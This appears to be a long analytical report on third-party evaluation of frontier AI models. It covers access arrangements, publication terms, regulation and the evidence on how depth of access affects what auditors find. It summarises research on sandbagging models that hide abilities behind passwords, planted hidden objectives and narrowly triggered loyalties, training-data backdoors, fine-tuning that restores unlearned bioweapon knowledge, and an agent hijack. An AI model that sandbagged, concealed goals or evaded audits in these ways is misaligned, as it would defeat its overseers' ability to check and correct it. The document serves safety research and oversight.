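Even with the extra time, the researchers could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones notes that their report described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. METR put the cost at about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices, and OpenAI covered it. The researchers also could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

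Critics objected that the investigation's terms were too narrow because they covered a single week of activity and a fixed list of questions, which left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Under METR's own broader proposal for investigating such incidents, outsiders would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted and redacted the report. Companies don't have to let outsiders investigate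 an incident, so an investigator who is too harsh may not be invited back.

### Negotiating what evaluators may publish

The attack increased the pressure for a more permanent arrangement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

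In the negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The fear is understandable in companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but information about how a model works may be both a trade secret and the evidence that the model is dangerous.

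Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

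Anthropic had already chosen its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, and announced the partnership on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red teaming, checking the models' alignment and testing their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that evaluators are meant to observe models during training, talk to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. The details were still undecided at the time.

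The terms METR obtained in October are the strongest of the year. Six of its staff received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the staff can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

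METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level of Anthropic's three-level access system. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may matter as much as the documents, because an outsider who doesn't know a record exists cannot ask to see it.

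### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations that each had a defined job:

- Apollo Research sends a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed.
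- Transluce examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

An outsider could not study these topics through the public product. Deep access lets Apollo check four claims in its first stage, the first being that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. For this stage, OpenAI gives Apollo training data, versions of models saved at different points in training, records of what OpenAI changed and examples of behaviour its monitors flagged.

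This access is still narrower than an employee's. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the assessor's team.

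The assignments are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but pointed out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

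OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and can ask OpenAI to formally confirm what they learn in conversation. Under its agreement, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This rule keeps employees' casual remarks from being reported as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use of undocumented evidence.

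The publication terms are better than those of the July pilot, in which the evaluators could not disclose redactions at all. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has therefore come closer to keeping its promise of editorial independence than its promise of employee-like access.

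A dispute over three dismissals made the programme harder to trust. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less if employees think talking is risky.

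### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Critics also doubt that an organisation can judge a company that selected it and can end its access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR admits it still needs to stay on good terms with the companies.

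More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement, and the number later passed 200. The letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings, for broad access and for protection from retaliation. It also says evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept payment that depends on their findings.

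Accenture appears to fail the test on commercial business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out, and Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, which could pay for far more people than METR can send. But a critical report might put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

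Goodfire's independence is also in question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. But its findings mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so the public should probably treat it as a skilled outside contractor and look to the other three for independent judgements.

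Evaluators have started writing down minimum conditions so that they don't have to negotiate them separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Companies can ignore the standard, but evaluators can cite it when refusing bad terms, and readers can use it to see which conditions an evaluator gave up.

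Proposals for frontier AI auditing would have outside auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, at four levels of assurance. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest is continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. An investigator who has to ask the company for missing transcripts has far less access than the highest level would require.

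Funding may determine how quickly this happens. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but far less than Anthropic has committed to a single consultancy. Philanthropy is also unpredictable. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common assessment fund, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was examining. Anthropic agrees that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

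More money would also pay for more people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He would still rather have METR there than not. His objection also partly supports OpenAI's narrow assignments, since a small team may do better with one well-defined question than with access to the whole company. The team should choose that question itself, but OpenAI requires evaluators to get its agreement first.

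### What the rules require

The EU has the strongest written expectations for outside evaluation. A company that has signed its code of practice and says it can't find suitable outside evaluators has to show that it looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The code calls for evaluators to get "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a company could argue that a few days with a public-facing version was enough, even if an evaluator argued that it needed the weights. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access for those evaluations.

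California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to give evaluators any particular access, though a developer that gave none would have to disclose that.

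The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed in September is voluntary. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord is a page long and does not say how evaluators should work. OpenAI cited the accord when announcing its four assessors. The November programme falls well short of what Altman had pledged, partly because it can satisfy the accord without doing more.

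Government testers mostly depend on companies' permission too. No British law entitles the UK AI Security Institute to a model that a company withholds. The institute has more staff and better security than most nonprofits, which makes companies more willing to share with it.

Courts and investigators can demand much more than invited evaluators can. Litigation can force a company to hand over documents it would never show an evaluator it had invited. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". However, litigation is slow and usually begins after something has gone wrong.

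### What an unaffiliated academic gets

Under these arrangements, a university researcher without a contract gets no access to unreleased models, internal records or staff. An agreement with METR or Apollo also does not protect anyone else who tests the same company's products.

The published reports can still be useful to academics. Apollo has promised to describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess, and other researchers could pursue some of those questions. But they will have trouble checking Apollo's conclusions, because the evidence may be confidential.

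Giving deep access to only a few evaluators also means relying on the judgement of those few. METR took part in five of the seven arrangements in the table, and OpenAI has since made it one of its four assessors, so a blind spot at METR could affect what the public learns about several companies at once. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. For now, an academic who suspects that METR has missed something can test the released model from an ordinary account, with all its safeguards on.

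## How much the depth of access changes what testers find

Supporters of vetted access assume that evaluators who can see inside a model, or inside the company that built it, will find failures that customers miss. If they are wrong, open-source tools and an ordinary account are enough for most purposes, and it matters much less who gets deeper access. Researchers have tested this assumption several times since 2025, usually by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. The results depend on the kind of access. Auditors have retrained models and read their training data to find things they could not find by talking to the models, but tools that read a model's internal activity have had mixed results.

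### How many conversations a rare failure takes

Suppose the invoice assistant conceals an error in one conversation out of 10,000. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n, where p = 1/10,000

The costs below use the earlier estimate of $3.27 for a long Petri conversation.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing the failure | Cost |
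|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $327 |
| 1,000 | 10% | $3,270 |
| 10,000 | 63% | $32,700 |
| 30,000 | 95% | $98,100 |

An audit of 100 conversations would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000, yet a company with a million conversations a day would see it about 100 times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) likewise notes that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

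Rate limits can matter as much as money. A conversation of 30 turns takes 30 requests to the target, so 30,000 conversations take 900,000 requests. If the developer allows 50 requests a minute, the test has to run day and night for 12.5 days. An evaluator with one week would complete 16,800 conversations and have an 81% chance of seeing the failure. At 10 requests a minute, the chance falls to 29%.

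A failure that shows up in a single short answer is much cheaper to look for. Each trial costs about a cent at the same prices, so 30,000 trials cost roughly $300, not counting the cost of judging the answers. Judging is hard because only about three of the 30,000 answers would contain the failure, while a judge model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce about 300 false alarms.

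Testers can do far better by guessing where a failure is likely. Perhaps the assistant mostly hides errors when the payment has already gone out, and does so in one such conversation out of 100. A tester who concentrates on that situation needs about 300 conversations, which cost just under $1,000. This is why a skilled red teamer with an ordinary account can beat a large random test. However, the tester can't work out the failure rate in ordinary use without also knowing how often that situation arises. If the guess is wrong, running more conversations may not help.

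### Getting more from each query

Grey-box access can replace some of this sampling, because a tester who can see the probability of each possible next token doesn't have to wait for a rare answer to appear. If the false denial consists of four tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the model will write it with a probability of:

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The tester has used a single calculation to find an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. The calculation covers only one wording of the denial, so the total probability of a false denial is higher.

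Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in a test. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely each request was to get a harmful answer. If the probabilities for n requests are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

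Much of this risk usually comes from a few unusually effective requests, so forecasting it requires estimating how effective the best request will be in a much larger set. The researchers converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in a small test. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how often requests scored at least that high, and extended it to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

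A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a release decision. In a related test, the method underestimated the most effective request about a third of the time. It also assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive later, but a determined attacker can send requests that don't.

Other methods use a model's internals to estimate the probability of even rarer events. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two on small models. One searched for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other extrapolated from the scores the model gives to possible outputs. Both beat plain sampling, and the search did best. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that such searches often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimate their probability as zero. Its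 approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of four steps has a 1-in-10 chance given the previous one, the event has a 1-in-10,000 chance, and a tester can estimate each step from a few hundred samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to identify half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure, then shifts more of the sampling budget to them. A customer who sees only finished text cannot use this method.

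### The 2024 argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues started much of this debate in January 2024, when outside evaluators could do little more than send queries to the leading closed models. They argued that rigorous audits also need access to a model's internals, because queries can never cover all possible inputs. Gradients can guide the search for a successful attack, fine-tuning can restore abilities that safety training has only suppressed, and activations can show what information the model is using.

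In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model is sycophantic, tailoring its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model won't flatter conservatives and liberals differently.

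The argument for deeper access was weaker for language models than for other kinds of AI. Gradient-based attacks dominate research on image models because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text comes in separate tokens, so gradients are harder to use, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer, and shows how the system would behave in use. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

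### Three levels of access

In 2026, Charnock and colleagues combined their three dimensions (model access, information and time) into three levels to make the discussion more precise. They think the levels correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one; chains of thought; a switch for the classifiers; basic information; at least 20 business days | Find obvious flaws and tell a refusal from a lack of ability | Misuse of the less protected versions, and demands on staff time |
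| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling, classifier responses and details of internal tests | Bring back suppressed abilities, estimate rates with fewer samples and target weak safeguards | Clues to the model's size and architecture, and leaks of ways around the safeguards |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the classifiers, detailed training-data information and full internal reports; more than 20 business days | Look for internal signs of deception, trace flaws to the training data and check the company's claims | Reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly even its weights, and leaks of training methods |

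Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. Both have "black-box access", but only the evaluator can turn off the classifiers and compare saved versions from different points in training. Good results from black-box methods in an experiment may therefore be weak evidence of what someone with a public account could find.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026, although some of the autumn arrangements may have changed that. Casper and colleagues discuss a proposal to protect the weights by letting auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one.

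In practice, time has often been the tightest limit. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, as they later did with Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with less than about three weeks to find mainly the obvious problems. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But most deeper access takes more time to use, so a week of white-box access is less useful than it seems. During longer tests, the developer may change the model so much that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it releases.

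### Retraining a model to find what it can do

Fine-tuning has the best evidence of any form of deeper access. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight published methods to make Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon. With one model from earlier work, this gave them 65 versions. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model by retraining it, removing weights or altering its activations.

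The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for four of the methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
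| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering brought almost all of it back. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, so an evaluator could repeat it with little computing power. Tamper attack resistance held up better, but it left the model barely able to write fluent text.

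The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. When the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private input attack that most of the researchers had not seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60. The comparison is demanding because some of the input attacks used gradients or token probabilities, which ordinary customers don't have.

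The results apply directly to open-weight models, but what they mean for a closed model is less clear. Fine-tuning showed that the first model in the table still contained the knowledge, but input attacks in the experiment extracted little of it. The 28% may underestimate what a future jailbreak could achieve and the 66% probably overestimates it, so a cautious developer should want both figures. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results modestly improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. All their models derived from Llama 3 8B, and others may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks, defences and scoring methods in a single toolkit, which should make broader comparisons easier.

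Retraining also helped in a game about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) divided researchers into two teams. The red team prepared five models, three of them honest and two that performed badly on purpose unless the input contained a hidden password. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

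The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and was confident that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model fit for release. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but they also reacted to the harmless habits, and the blue team didn't trust them enough.

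The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Cedar's performance jumped after the team trained it on a single correct example, and the team now concluded that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also cleared one honest model, but it withdrew its correct accusation against the other sandbagger. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

That small improvement understates the value of retraining, because the blue team ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that the same method would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another honest model if the team had tried it on them. Training on one correct example of the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that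 developers use this kind of training before measuring dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

A related method may find hidden behaviour as well as hidden ability. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out a planted behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked only in controlled settings so far, and nobody has compared it with other audit tools.

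### Looking for planted behaviour

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the game that inspired much of this work. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams with different kinds of access to find out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that read the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model about it did not work under realistic conditions. But with only four teams and one model, nobody can separate the effect of access from the effect of the teams' skill.

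AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting to it, which produced 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

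| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus Petri transcripts from its default scenarios | 30.9% |
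| Chat plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools overall all worked through the target's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed the target's internals helped with the easiest group of models, where their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. With the more secretive models, they made the agent perform slightly worse.

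The helper model made a large difference because the agent used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When it did get useful evidence, it often failed to see what the evidence implied. For example, internal features related to programming-contest formats should have led it to suspect that the model cheated on coding tests, but it asked general questions about puzzles instead. Steering for honesty made the results worse because the steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have. The benchmark therefore measures how well a fairly small model uses each kind of access, and a stronger agent or a human specialist might get more from the internals.

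These results do not show that a public account is enough, because an outsider may need permission to use the techniques that did best. Writing the start of a model's reply counts as a black-box technique, but many commercial providers no longer allow it, and raw text completion also bypasses the usual chat format. The scoring was also generous, since an auditor who made ten accusations against a real company, nine of them false, would soon lose credibility.

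No tool worked well on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the more effective training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Lamerton and Roger made the search even harder by planting a behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. They trained three sizes of another open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions, and very rarely otherwise.

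Five black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. Petri also failed to distinguish the altered models from normal ones. The tests were small, with 30 answers for each technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. By the earlier formula, a technique that finds nothing in 30 answers could still have a success rate of up to about 10%, so a much longer search might have found something.

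Reading the training data worked better. A model that checked 100 random training conversations for anything worrying found some of the planted ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though its accuracy fell as they became rarer. This is good evidence for outside-the-box access, because customers can't see the training data. But a real attacker could use a much smaller share. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of 100 documents from a normal training set would almost certainly contain none of them, so an evaluator would have to scan the whole set.

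### Planted flaws and real ones

Across these experiments, the most useful kind of access depends on the failure testers are looking for. Conversation is enough to find a habit such as flattery, which appears in ordinary answers. Testers need to retrain the model to find suppressed knowledge or sandbagging, and they may need the training data to find behaviour with a narrow trigger. The evidence that reading activations helps is weaker, though *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) often found substantial bias in models that seemed nearly unbiased in black-box tests, and confirmed it with a different black-box test.

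If these results hold for frontier models, testers could get much of the benefit of deeper access at AL2, without the developer handing over the weights. The developer would still have to show someone the training data, but a small team could examine it on the developer's premises. Outsiders with public accounts could continue to look for the more common failures.

Planted flaws could mislead in either direction, however. Researchers usually plant them with brief extra training, which changes a small part of the model and may leave clear traces. A flaw that developed gradually over months of training could be more spread out and harder to see in the activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. White-box tools may therefore look better in these experiments than they are. The passwords in the sandbagging game may also have made hidden abilities easier to recover than they would be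 in a model that hid them on its own.

Other features make the planted flaws unrealistically hard to find. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models to fool the investigators, which is a fair test for deliberate sabotage by a developer but not for underperformance that arises by accident. Because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, they could do so without reasoning about it, and auditors could not catch them by reading their chains of thought. A frontier model that learned to underperform on its own might write down its plan, as some models have done in other tests.

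The auditors also knew roughly what they were looking for, because every AuditBench model contained one planted behaviour. The agent never had to conclude that a model had none. Real evaluators don't know whether a model has a flaw, and will sometimes report one that isn't there. Taylor and colleagues included honest models for this reason, and false accusations were one of the blue team's main problems.

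### An experiment on a real model

A developer could largely settle how much depth of access matters by running an experiment on a frontier model with flaws that nobody planted. Developers find such flaws in internal testing and after release, and don't publish all of them. The developer could choose a set of unpublished flaws, have an independent referee seal the list, and invite outside teams to examine the version of the model that had them. The referee would randomly assign each team a level of access (a public account, AL1, AL2 or AL3) and a time limit (one week or 20 business days). Every team would get the same computing budget.

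The referee would count the listed flaws each team found, the new flaws it discovered, and the false claims it made. Some teams should also test a version in which the developer had fixed the listed flaws, to see how often they reported problems that were no longer there. Comparing the one-week and 20-day results would show whether AL3 is still worth having when teams have only a week to use it.

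The experiment would have to be much larger than the games so far. To reliably distinguish a 75% chance of finding a flaw from a 50% chance, each access level would need about 58 independent attempts. Six teams looking for ten flaws each would make 60 attempts, but attempts by the same team are not fully independent, so more would be needed. Testing four access levels would therefore take at least 24 teams, and more to measure the effect of time separately. AI agents could do some of the work cheaply, as they did in AuditBench. A developer could also use a retired model, whose secrets are worth less to competitors, as long as the flaws on the list had never become public.

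## What open tools and open-weight models can replace, and what they cannot

Most outside researchers will never get deep access to an unreleased frontier model, but they can download Petri and an open-weight model to study in place of a closed one. How well these substitutes work depends on the job. The table divides red teaming into nine jobs and gives, for each, the closest publicly available substitute, what it lacks compared with a laboratory's own resources, and whether the main obstacle is software, computing power or permission.

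| Job | Closest open equivalent | What is missing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Petri's scenarios, and Bloom to generate more | Real system prompts and records of how companies use their models | Permission |
| Multi-turn audits of released models | Petri, with Dish for coding agents | A budget for large studies, hidden reasoning and protection from account bans | Computing power, then permission |
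| Scoring | Judge models with published criteria | Reliable verdicts on long transcripts | Software, and people to check it |
| Testing without safeguards | Open-weight models retrained not to refuse | A closed model with its classifiers off | Permission |
| Testing before release | None for closed models | The unreleased model | Permission |
| Training an attacker | Published methods, and open-weight models to start from | A training run on the scale of GPT-Red's, and a closed target that learns to defend itself | Computing power, then permission |
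| Examining training runs | The few models whose developers also publish training data and code | Data, saved versions and logs from a frontier model's training | Permission |
| Watching how a company uses models internally | None, though a test can simulate it | Logs, monitoring systems and staff | Permission |
| Fixing what testers find | Anthropic's open harness for trying out fixes on small models | Control of the model that people actually use | Permission |

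Permission is the main obstacle in six of the nine jobs, including safeguard testing, and better code will not remove it. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began looking for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's protections from biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans accounts.

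AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing product settings, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining classifiers. After these changes, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. This makes the safeguards stronger, but it would also stop an independent researcher with AISI's skills and methods.

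Skilled testers can still find serious flaws in a released product. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and in about half of its attempts it took over the computer the agent was using. The team attacked the released version, though early access had helped them understand the system. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

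Open tools help very little in examining how a company trains its models or uses them internally, because the evidence is in the company's own records. For example, the non-public material METR (2026) saw when reviewing Anthropic's risk report included a draft critique by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their internal safety evaluations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

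Anthropic and OpenAI had fairly shallow access when they tested each other's models. They used the public APIs, and each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interrupted the other's tests. Anthropic could not read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, so it left out evaluations that depended on that reasoning. It also left out o3-pro because Anthropic's software did not work well with that model's API. Anthropic's main auditing model was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4, which ordinary customers could not use.

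With this auditor, Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as developing spyware or planning attacks, if the system prompt encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, and several first suggested that users who seemed delusional get help but eventually encouraged their beliefs. On most tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of the transcripts, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

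OpenAI (2025) published its own results on the same day. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the Claude models generally did well at choosing between conflicting instructions. In tests for invented facts, they often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

An outsider with Anthropic's code and an ordinary account could have learned much of this. The models were public, and a thousand conversations of the length Anthropic mostly used would cost roughly $3,300 at the earlier Petri estimate. Flattery and encouragement of delusions are visible in the replies, and a tester can try to elicit them without mentioning weapons or drugs. The misuse findings would have been harder to get because the filters might have blocked the replies and the developer might have closed the account. The outsider would also have needed an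 auditor model that would write the harmful requests.

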